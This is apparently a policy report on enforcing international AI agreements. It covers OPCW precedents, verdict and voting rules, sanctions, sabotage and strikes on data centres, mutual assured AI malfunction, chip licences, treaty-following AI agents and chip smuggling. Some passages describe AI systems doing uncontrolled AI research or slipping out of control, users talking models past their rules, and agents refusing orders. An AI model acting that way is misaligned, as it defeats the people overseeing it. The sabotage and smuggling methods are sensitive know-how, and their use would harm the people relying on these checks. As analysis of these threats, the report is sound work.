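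More evidence has appeared since. A team of former OPCW officials interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. Two described an aircraft over the al-Jaili oil refinery in September 2024, then barrel-like objects and strange smells. They said about 20 workers developed acute breathing problems, according to The Leader (2026). The former officials found the accounts of exposure to toxic chemicals credible, but didn't conclude that anyone had used a chemical weapon. Human Rights Watch says it has strong evidence of chlorine use in some attacks. The Washington Post obtained documents that pointed to a possible stockpile, but said proof would require access to sites, witnesses and physical evidence. Sudan says it uses its chlorine for water purification and other civilian purposes.

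In November 2026 the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said that "no detailed information has been shared with the secretariat", the OPCW's permanent staff. Sky News Arabia reported this as a complaint that Sudan was withholding information. But the English wording doesn't single out Sudan, and Dallafior then urged any state with evidence to hand it over, confidentially if necessary. This suggests that Washington hadn't given the OPCW the details behind its finding either.

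On 24 November the conference approved a list of five African members for the Executive Council that left out Sudan. Council members serve two-year terms and Sudan's runs until May 2027, so this was not an expulsion, although some news outlets treated it as one. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that Rwanda also dropped off the list, while Angola, Cameroon and Morocco kept their seats. The United States had threatened in March to reconsider Sudan's place on the Council (allAfrica, 2026), so the allegations may have influenced the choice, but the change of seats is not a finding of guilt.

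The OPCW has not established whether anyone used chemical weapons in Sudan. The case has stalled because Sudan says it needs the American data to investigate, and the OPCW's Secretariat has "no authority to act on its own initiative," as Director-General Fernando Arias said in March 2026. He said the Secretariat had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action. The United States could get the case moving by sharing its evidence or demanding a challenge inspection.

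### Who could rule on a training run

An AI agreement could stall in the same way if inspectors had to wait for governments to share intelligence. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids part of the problem by giving a technical body its own monitoring data. The body must pass that data unfiltered to the United States and China, which would initially make up the Executive Council that decides whether someone violated the agreement.

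The technical body could estimate how many operations a run used and how uncertain that estimate was. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations and the inspectors estimate 1.1 × 10²⁴, with an error of up to 20%. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.88 to 1.32 × 10²⁴, so they couldn't say whether the run broke the limit. If they estimated 10²⁵ with the same error, the run would clearly have broken the limit, but the Council would still have to decide how serious the breach was.

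Other treaties leave room for minor breaches. Revill and colleagues note that the nuclear agency didn't use the term "non-compliance" for certain breaches by Egypt, Libya, South Korea and Romania. The draft by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. It presumes that any unauthorised development over the limits aims at superintelligence, so the accuser wouldn't have to prove intent. That makes sense for a hidden training run a hundred times over the limit, but it would treat a university that miscounted by 30% in much the same way.

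A workable definition of a serious breach could consider both its size and whether it was concealed. If an operator slightly exceeded the limit and reported it, the response would be corrections and closer monitoring. A training run at ten times the limit would be serious whatever its purpose, because the model might already be dangerous. Deliberately hiding chips or falsifying records would also be serious, even before anyone had used the chips, because the parties could no longer trust the accounts they relied on for other judgements.

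The same distinction applies to autonomous weapons. One strike without the required human approval might be an operator's mistake, but an army that disabled the approval circuit on thousands of drones would violate the treaty's core purpose. Investigators would have to establish what the weapon did and who it belonged to, as they do after a chemical attack.

### When a state refuses access

A refusal is evidence of guilt, but how strong it is depends on how often honest states also refuse. Suppose one suspected site in ten really hosts a forbidden run, guilty states refuse inspectors 90% of the time and honest ones 30% of the time, to protect other secrets. After a refusal, the chance of guilt is

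0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%.

If inspectors offered a less intrusive visit, with sensitive rooms closed and tests that showed only a pass or fail, honest states might refuse only 5% of the time. A refusal would then raise the chance of guilt to 67%, so offering such a visit is useful even when the accused state turns it down.

The agreement could also make refusing an inspection a violation in itself, so that nobody had to guess what was inside a site. There is a precedent from 1993, when North Korea kept inspectors out of two suspected waste sites. The IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance without having to show that it had built a bomb, and reported that the agency couldn't rule out that nuclear material had gone missing.

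For training limits, the parties could assume that a site closed to inspectors had used all its chips for a forbidden run. Ten thousand H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in ten days, so if a site with that many chips refused inspection for ten days, the parties would treat it as having done a run of that size. An honest operator could clear itself by opening the site and its records. This rule would be harsh on military data centres, so governments would need to agree in advance on a less intrusive procedure for them.

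### How fast a ruling must come

The CWC's timetable is too slow for AI. A state can take ten days to answer a request for clarification, although its accuser can skip this step. Inspectors could then take five days to get inside the site and three and a half days to carry out a challenge inspection, and they have another 30 days to finish their report. About seven weeks could therefore pass before the Council considers the final report. In that time, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, 170 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

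Their draft allows five days for clarification and 24 hours for access once the Council approves an inspection. Even in six days, the same site could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Shortening the deadlines further would help only a little, since the site could pass 10²⁴ operations in seven hours.

The parties would do better to pause the chips before judging whether a violation occurred. Inspectors already on site could order a pause of, say, 72 hours while they checked the records. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, pausing 100,000 of them for three days would cost about $14 million, which the parties could refund if the suspicion proved wrong. The draft lets the technical body pause a run that shows worrying capabilities, but either Council member can veto the body's decisions.

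A rival could abuse this power. The draft permits up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If each came with a three-day pause at the same data centre, the site would lose 60 days, or 16% of the year. The agreement would therefore need to limit pauses per site and require stronger evidence for each extension. A secret site has no inspectors to order a pause, so other countries would have to rely on an accusation and a challenge inspection, which would take longer.

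### Keeping a great power from blocking the verdict

Scher and colleagues would require the Council to decide by consensus. If its only members were the United States and China, either could block a finding against itself. Either could also block a challenge inspection on its own territory, which a state accused under the Chemical Weapons Convention can't do.

Their rule for approving training works much better. A run large enough to need approval can't start without written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country can veto a run it finds suspicious. Once a violation has occurred, the accused country can use its veto to block the verdict. The drafters should therefore forbid activities until both sides approve them wherever possible, so that the chips stay idle if the two disagree. This approach can't settle a dispute over a run that has already happened.

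Excluding the accused from the vote doesn't work in a council of two, because the accuser would then decide alone. A larger council would help. The table assumes a council made up of the accuser, the accused and seven other states, where only those seven vote.

| Rule for finding a violation | Can the accused block it? | Can the accuser decide alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States and China must both agree | Yes | No |
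| Only the accuser votes | No | Yes |
| Four of the seven other states | Only if four don't support the finding | No |
| Five of the seven other states | Only if three don't support the finding | No |

The choice of the seven states would matter as much as the voting rule. China would object to a group full of American allies, even though the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have strong claims to a seat because they supply the chip industry. The United States and China could each pick three states and choose the seventh together. If every state sided with the power that picked it, a four-vote rule would leave the decision to the jointly chosen state. A five-vote rule would require at least one state picked by the accused power to vote against that power. Four votes might be enough to order an inspection, with five needed to find a serious breach.

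Neither power is likely to accept this soon. A great power that couldn't block a verdict could also try to stop the court from working. In the World Trade Organization, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The United States responded by blocking the appointment of appeal judges, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear new cases. An AI agreement would need appointments and funding that continue automatically when its members disagree.

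### Technical experts or governments

Technical staff are more credible judges of fact than a rival government. Revill and colleagues noted in 2019 that no member state had openly challenged the IAEA staff's technical findings, although Iran has since accused the agency of bias. An accusation is harder to assess when the accusing government keeps its evidence secret, as in Sudan. In the dispute over the 1987 missile treaty, secrecy and selective releases of intelligence helped prevent a settlement.

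To earn this trust, experts need competent and impartial staff, scientifically tested methods, enough money and strict adherence to agreed procedures, according to Revill and colleagues. AI inspectors would struggle especially with the tested methods, because many of the tools for checking what chips compute have worked only in small experiments.

One argument for leaving the verdict to governments is that inspectors can calculate the size of a training run but have no special authority to decide whether it justifies a confrontation between nuclear powers. Governments also hold much of the intelligence and would have to carry out any response. If experts could trigger penalties on their own, the United States and China would probably fight over every expert's appointment or refuse to join.

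The two tasks can be separated. The technical body could publish its finding and margin of error without anyone's permission, and governments could then decide how serious the breach was and what to do. The OPCW already works roughly this way in Syria. States use its findings when they prepare sanctions, but the OPCW itself is neither a court nor a prosecutor, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss becomes first woman to head chemical weapons body*.

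A published finding would be useful even if the accused power blocked the formal verdict. Washington wouldn't need an independent finding to believe that China had cheated, but the Dutch or South Korean government might want one before it stopped selling chipmaking equipment or memory chips to China. A finding against the United States would also make it harder for Washington to persuade those governments that nothing had happened.

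## Penalties against states, from suspension to force

In his 1961 article "After Detection – What?", Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that arms control experts were focusing mainly on how to catch violators and neglecting what would happen next. He reasoned that a government that expects no serious consequences has little reason to fear exposure. Events in the 1930s supported his argument. In March 1935 Germany announced an air force and a mass army, both of which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35% as large as Britain's.

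### Losing a vote

In April 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights. Syria could no longer vote at their conference, sit on the Executive Council or hold office in the OPCW. Assad still didn't make a full declaration of Syria's chemical weapons program.

The suspension of Syria's rights may have been more useful after Assad fell, because his successors wanted the rights back and regained them after declaring hidden weapons. But they had other reasons to cooperate, including foreign help. Britain has given £3.5 million towards the OPCW's work in Syria since Assad's fall, according to the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. In the same statement, Britain called Russia's conduct the greatest threat to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members have repeatedly voted to keep Russia off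 the Executive Council, a milder penalty than Syria's.

An AI agreement run only by the United States and China would stop functioning if it suspended either of them. In a larger agreement, a violator could lose its vote and its access to other members' monitoring data. Inspections of its own data centres would have to continue, or the penalty would free it from those checks.

### Trade limits and sanctions

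Members can also stop selling a violator what it needs. In November 2023 the OPCW's members recommended that governments stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and the equipment to make them. Assad fell a year later, before it was clear whether the measure had hurt his chemical weapons programme.

North Korea faced much harsher measures. The Security Council imposed sanctions after its first nuclear test in 2006. By the end of 2017 the Council had banned its exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood and capped its imports of refined oil. North Korea's recorded exports fell by roughly nine tenths, but it carried out five more nuclear tests after 2006, and estimates in 2025 put its arsenal at about 50 warheads. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that it has also stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. The sanctions began after North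 Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb, so they had to get it to give up a weapon, which is harder than getting a state not to build one.

Sanctions achieved more against Iran. UN measures from 2006, and an American and European campaign against its oil sales from 2012, helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. In 2018 the United States left the deal and reimposed its sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that weapons use. A government has less reason to give in to sanctions if it doubts that giving in will end them.

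The deal also contained a way around the Security Council veto, known as snapback. If a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to let the sanctions return, but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so Iran could keep trading with two of its most important partners.

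An AI agreement could copy this idea by having agreed penalties start automatically after a technical finding, unless a majority voted to stop them. But the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are also the hardest to sanction. When the United States sharply raised tariffs on China in April 2025, China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets. Some car factories ran short, and the two governments agreed to a truce within weeks. Sanctions also tend to take years to change a government's behaviour, while 100,000 H100s can finish a frontier training run in about five months.

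Sanctions would be even less effective against autonomous weapons, because their parts are common. Despite sanctions on Russia, investigators have found Western-made chips in Russian drones that Ukraine shot down.

### Withholding chips and the tools to make them

Large-scale AI development depends on chips from a few suppliers, so a ban on selling them would hurt more than most sanctions. American restrictions since 2022 have made it harder for China to acquire computing power, though Chinese companies still train strong models.

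A ban on new chips leaves the violator with those it already has. Suppose it owns 500,000 H100s and loses a fifth of them each year to faults and age. After three years it would still have 256,000, enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about eight weeks. A violator with only 10,000 would need four years for the same run and couldn't buy more chips to speed it up. The ban is therefore a serious threat to a small country that imports its chips, but it would take years to constrain a major power.

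Withholding chipmaking machines takes even longer to have an effect, unless the violator depends on foreign engineers and spare parts to keep its existing machines running. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. They suggest that members could also stop non-members from renting members' chips or using their AI models remotely.

### Sabotage and airstrikes against Iran

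Sabotage can damage a programme even if its government has not agreed to stop it. The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, caused Iranian centrifuges to break down around 2010. It probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), and Iran went on enriching uranium.

A similar attack on an AI programme might corrupt the training data, alter the model's weights or disrupt the cooling. Developers measure a model's performance and save copies throughout training, so they would lose only about a day's work if they noticed the damage after a day. If an attack quietly made the model worse for three weeks, they might lose all three, plus the time it took to find the cause. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage easier to disguise, as *Superintelligence Strategy*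 points out.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The United States joined nine days later, and its targets included Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. The strikes delayed Iran's programme by a few months, according to a leaked early American assessment, or by up to two years, according to a later Pentagon estimate.

The attacks also made the programme harder to monitor. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began, enough for perhaps ten bombs after further enrichment. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but by the end of 2025 they hadn't visited the bombed enrichment plants and couldn't verify where the uranium was.

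The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, which suggests that neither thought the first strikes had settled its dispute with Iran. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, according to Bug's *Popravak podatkovnih centara u UAE-u i Bahreinu trajat će mjesecima*, but it didn't last. Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026) reports that in July Iran accused the United States of striking the construction site of Iran's Darkhovin nuclear power plant, but didn't disclose the extent of the damage.

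Outsiders can only estimate how much of a bombed programme survives unless inspectors reach the sites, and a government under attack has little reason to let them in. The same would be true of AI. Satellites could show that a data centre was in ruins, but not whether its owners had moved the best chips out beforehand.

### When Iran attacked data centres

Iran's retaliation offers some of the first evidence of what happens when a state attacks large data centres. In early March 2026 its drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed near a site in Bahrain damaged it too. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting caused more damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

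More than six months later, sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers permanently lost data. Iran claimed in July that its cruise missiles had completely destroyed the Bahrain site, but Bahrain hadn't confirmed this when Daily Pakistan reported the claim.

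AI data centres tend to be larger and far more expensive. Hindustan Times puts their cost at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so the 5-gigawatt complex planned for Abu Dhabi could cost at least $250 billion. Emirati officials have suggested building underground and placing drone defences nearby.

A few drones can evidently disable a data centre for months. But the wider disruption was limited, according to AP, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. A state AI project with spare chips and copies of its weights elsewhere could also move its work, losing computing power but keeping the model.

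### The draft agreement's penalties

Scher and colleagues would turn most of these penalties into an agreed procedure. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can:

- require more monitoring or tighter limits on the violator's AI work
- require the violator to give up AI hardware
- call for sanctions
- recommend Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes on AI hardware.

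A member may take Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, is breaking or about to break the limits to build superintelligence. Unless the matter is urgent, it must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The response must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker may not use it to take territory or overthrow a government. The attacker must also publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

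The attacker doesn't need the Council's approval, so China couldn't use its vote to prevent an American attack on an illegal Chinese data centre. But the United States would act on its own reading of the evidence, and because the Council decides by consensus, the United States could block a finding that the attack was unjustified.

The legal basis for using force is doubtful too. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run isn't obviously an attack. Members might consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, but that consent wouldn't cover countries that never joined.

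Scher and colleagues reply that states already take such action, as the strikes on Iran show, and that no treaty can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires. They argue that spelling out the threat makes it a better deterrent and lets the parties limit its use.

A state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack it. These exit terms go beyond the precedents that Scher and colleagues found.

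### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think states will threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one itself.

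They reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals and perhaps disable their nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals can't accept either outcome, and AI projects are vulnerable to spies, hackers and missiles. Any state that races ahead should therefore expect others to sabotage its project, and this should persuade it to hold back.

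They mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. In their example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

Their response escalates in steps. The last column of the table gives rough estimates, based partly on what happened in Iran and the Gulf.

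| Step | Example | Likely loss to the project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages | Secrets, but no working time |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a training run or making chips fail | Days or weeks |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling power or cooling, or deleting code | Weeks, or longer if equipment breaks |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant | Months of that site's capacity |
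| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centres or unrelated targets | Impossible to predict |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to discuss these steps in advance, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. They also want large data centres built far from cities and chips kept away from reckless governments. They suggest an understanding that states will not fortify AI projects, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The threat of sabotage could push states to accept inspections, and eventually switches that several countries could use jointly to shut a project down.

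### Would threats stop an AI project?

Both proposals need a clear sign that a state has gone too far. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, as Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, but AI takes over research gradually. MIRI expects states to advance in steps too small to justify an attack. It also considers MAIM circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed to obtain them by making that threat. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over such red lines, and some warned that defining a threshold more exactly makes it match the real danger less closely.

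Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. The United States hasn't said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested this by taking down its power grid. But a blackout is sudden and everyone notices it, while it would be much harder to agree on when AI had taken over too much of a laboratory's research.

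MIRI would therefore draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. The draft agreement does roughly this by limiting chips and training operations. Inspectors can check those limits, but the limits also forbid much harmless work.

Second, sabotage may only delay a project. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI programmes, which slowed both down but never stopped either. RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues add that a state gains little by giving up its project voluntarily if the only penalty for continuing is that others will stop it. If a successful project would be worth ten times its cost, sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time to make the project not worth attempting. Rivals who couldn't manage that would have to threaten something beyond the project,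 which makes a wider war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats would be useful even if a state raced anyway. That state would have to spend money on defence instead of research, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This is plausible, but slowing a determined violator achieves much less than making it comply.

#### Hardened and scattered sites

A state could try to protect its project by building it underground. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in. The delay and expense are good reasons to expect few underground sites soon, but a government that thought its survival was at stake might build one anyway.

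Spreading the work across several sites could be easier. Suppose a state has 500,000 H100s divided equally among ten data centres and an attack disables seven of them. The remaining 150,000 chips could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 97 days, if they could work together efficiently. A cyberattack might also fail to spread between sites with different hardware and operators.

Better computer security could make this problem more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could deter them only by threatening missile strikes. States would lose the milder responses that might have avoided a war.

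#### Attacking the wrong project

Suppose intelligence agencies detect 90% of projects that violate the limits but also wrongly suspect 10% of those that don't. If one project in 20 violates them, only 32% of the suspected projects would be violations, so if an attacker struck every suspected project, about two in three strikes would hit a compliant one. Inspectors could improve these odds by checking the suspected projects before any attack.

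Rehman and colleagues worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence, and say that the inspections and talks they propose would reduce the danger. They are right that states could attack by mistake even without MAIM. But a doctrine of striking before a project succeeds gives states less time to check their intelligence.

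#### Threatening a nuclear power

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but attacked neither. Both countries now have nuclear weapons, which makes an attack far more dangerous. Iran had none when Israel and the United States bombed it. The most important parties to an AI agreement are nuclear powers, so threats of military force are least believable against the countries whose compliance matters most.

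Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that governments will come to see sabotage as self-defence. Their argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for airstrikes, because nuclear powers already hack one another without going to war.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to an AI race in any case. Suppose a first strike costs *I*, succeeds with probability π and wins a prize *V*, while failure brings damage *D*. The strike is worthwhile only if

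*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π

If *I* is 1, *D* is 1,000 and π is 10%, the prize has to be worth more than 9,010. Doubling the damage raises this to 18,010, so the worse nuclear war would be, the more sense it makes to wait. In an AI race, making the disaster worse does much less to encourage restraint, because a state that waits might lose everything to the winner and would also suffer if the winner lost control of its system.

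This assumes that the winner takes everything, which Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt because the United States and China are probably only months apart. But a government that believed the winner would take everything might act recklessly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a country that feared for its sovereignty could decide that stopping its rival was worth risking nuclear war.

Two RAND essays propose ways to make such threats less necessary. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose making the AI industry better able to withstand an attack, so that rivals gain less by attacking it. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects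 staying vulnerable.

### Chips that need permission to work

Suspension, sanctions and attacks all require a government to decide to act. A chip could instead stop working unless governments approved its use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes devices that would put AI chips in a tamper-resistant casing with a separate security processor. The processor could report what a chip had done, refuse work that broke the agreed rules, or require an operating licence that expires.

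Licences would make a veto work in favour of enforcement, as the draft agreement's rule for approving training runs does. If the United States and China both had to approve each renewal, either could let the other's licences lapse. Scher and colleagues mention this option, along with switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's large clusters.

With a 30-day licence, 100,000 H100s could perform about 10²⁶ operations before the licence expired and they stopped. That is too little for a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, but a hundred times the limit in the draft agreement. To enforce the draft agreement's limit by expiry alone, the licence would have to last less than seven hours, which would also make chips useless within hours of a dispute or a technical fault. A rule that blocked large training runs directly would therefore be more practical.

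The United States and China would each worry about who had designed the device. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest an open design, with all sides justifying each choice. If that left too much distrust, each device could contain two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself whenever their outputs differed. Their example figure for the extra cost is 10%, compared with 5% for a single processor.

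Factories would need supervision too, since someone could tamper with a good design during manufacture. Inspectors who took apart one device in 1,000 would have a 63% chance of detecting the tampering if 1,000 devices were compromised, but only a 0.1% chance if just one was, and one might be enough to steal a powerful model.

Companies already use some of the parts in commercial security systems, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that these would survive attacks by a determined government. The casing may need a completely new design, and older chips would lack the device.

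Governments might reject even a device that worked perfectly. In a crisis over Taiwan, China or the United States could let the other's licences lapse, shutting down chips that banks and hospitals depend on. Limiting the licences to training would reduce this danger, because existing AI services could continue. But each government would still have to trust that its rival had no hidden way to switch those services off.

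### AI agents that obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a similar restraint in software. A government's AI agents would follow its instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. For example, if an official ordered an agent to attack another member's power grid, the agent would refuse. A treaty could also forbid agents to carry out uncontrolled AI research, which MAIM is meant to deter.

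Governments might prefer this to inspectors who read their agents' instructions, which could contain military secrets. But inspectors would still need to know which agents a government was using. Whoever controls a model's weights can retrain the model or run another one without the restrictions. To rule this out, the parties would need hardware that ran only approved models, or another reliable way to check what was running.

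The idea is at an early stage. Developers already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained partly on the laws of war. But Scher and colleagues note that users can often talk current models into breaking their developers' rules. Treaties are also open to interpretation. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply the standard rules of treaty interpretation or having the parties set up a special body to settle disputes.

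Armies and intelligence services have reasons to object. They wouldn't want an agent to refuse an order in wartime because it interpreted a clause differently from their lawyers, and many of them want agents that can break into foreign networks. An autonomous weapon could likewise refuse to attack people, but its owner could replace the software before a battle.

*Demonstrating Restraint* considers whether a government could, on its own, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how its AI should behave. That would be easy, but a rival couldn't tell whether the government also had a version without the clause. *Treaty-Following AI* covers only agents that states deploy, so private companies could keep using agents that ignore the treaty unless national law stopped them.

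## Binding companies and chip traders through national law

An AI agreement would bind a chip trader in Singapore or an AI company in San Francisco only through national law, so each member would have to write its commitments into its own law. Weapons treaties have required this for decades, and many members still haven't done it properly.

### From treaty to criminal law

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, and to make such acts a crime, according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998) describes the convention as "not self-executing", so a prosecutor can't charge someone who makes sarin under the treaty itself.

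The OPCW looks for seven basic measures in each country, including penalties, controls on trade in listed chemicals and rules that cover citizens abroad. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists 166 of the convention's 193 parties as having reported some legislation by July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, and 130 as having covered all seven measures. The 27 parties that had reported no legislation had either passed none or not told the OPCW about it, and only nine of them answered its enquiry that year.

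A year earlier, OPCW (2024) counted 164 parties with some legislation and 128 with all seven measures. If two more countries completed their laws each year, the remaining 63 would all finish by about 2057.

Governments report these figures themselves, and the figures cover only which laws exist, not whether anyone enforces them. Some governments had reported more complete laws in earlier years, a discrepancy the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping. Many of the countries with gaps have little chemical industry, so the gaps may do little harm. But a smuggler can choose where to work, and may need only one country with weak laws.

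National law can also weaken a treaty. When the US Congress wrote the chemical weapons ban into law in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. In 2014 the Supreme Court narrowed the law too. Prosecutors had used it against a Pennsylvania woman who spread irritating chemicals on the car, mailbox and front door of her husband's lover, and the Court ruled that it didn't cover such a minor local crime. Under an AI agreement, an American court and a Chinese court could disagree about whether the same training run was illegal.

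The biological weapons ban contains a similar duty to legislate, but it has no organisation like the OPCW to follow it up. As CBW Events, a reporting service on the two treaties, puts it, "any treaty is essentially just a declaration of intent" without national measures.

### A Security Council order to legislate

In February 2004 the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. His network had supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea, and a factory in Malaysia had made some of the parts. Two months later the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which forbids states to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and orders every state to adopt and enforce laws against such efforts. The Council acted under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind all members, so the order also applies to states that never joined the weapons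 treaties.

By March 2026, 185 states had sent the UN Security Council's 1540 committee a first report on their laws, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). That is about 96% of UN members, but a state counts towards the total even if its report describes very little. Only 157 had named an official for the committee to contact.

The committee is meant to help states fill their gaps, but it has few experts and its members disagree about what those experts may do. In March 2026 it had six of its nine experts and no chair. The United States wants the experts to work with less supervision, while Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly. The United States has also complained that one Council member's objections kept the experts away from regional meetings. The committee must complete a full review by December 2027. States had until the end of May 2026 to send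 updated information, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

A similar resolution on AI chips could impose a duty on every country at once, without waiting for nearly 200 parliaments to ratify a treaty. The United States, China and Russia could each veto it, so it could pass only after at least the United States and China had reached an agreement. It could work without equally good laws everywhere, because the laws that matter most would be those of countries that make chips, host large data centres or lie on the trade routes between them. For example, the lack of a law in Malaysia could do more damage than the lack of one in fifty countries that handle hardly any AI chips.

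### How chips get past the American export controls

The closest existing test of AI-related enforcement is the American effort to keep advanced chips out of China. The US Commerce Department restricted exports of these chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. China never agreed to these controls, so they aren't arms control, but they give governments practice in tracking the chips that a limit on large-scale training would depend on.

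Smugglers usually buy chips through a shell company in another Asian country, which orders them as if for use there and then sends them on to China. Some smugglers relabel the cargo as tea or toys. These details come from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a study for the American think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

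In one case reported in the press, a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian company and rented space in a data centre there. The chips stayed in the data centre for some weeks, in case Nvidia's staff came to check, and then went to China, so a single visit could only have shown that they had arrived.

Nvidia mostly sells to companies that build its chips into servers, and these companies often sell through several layers of distributors. Each company knows its own customer but not necessarily the final one. American law also gives them little reason to find out, because an exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the export controls, can impose civil penalties without showing that the exporter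 knew of the violation, but Grunewald and Fist report that it is reluctant to do so.

### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. The 2025 study puts the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.
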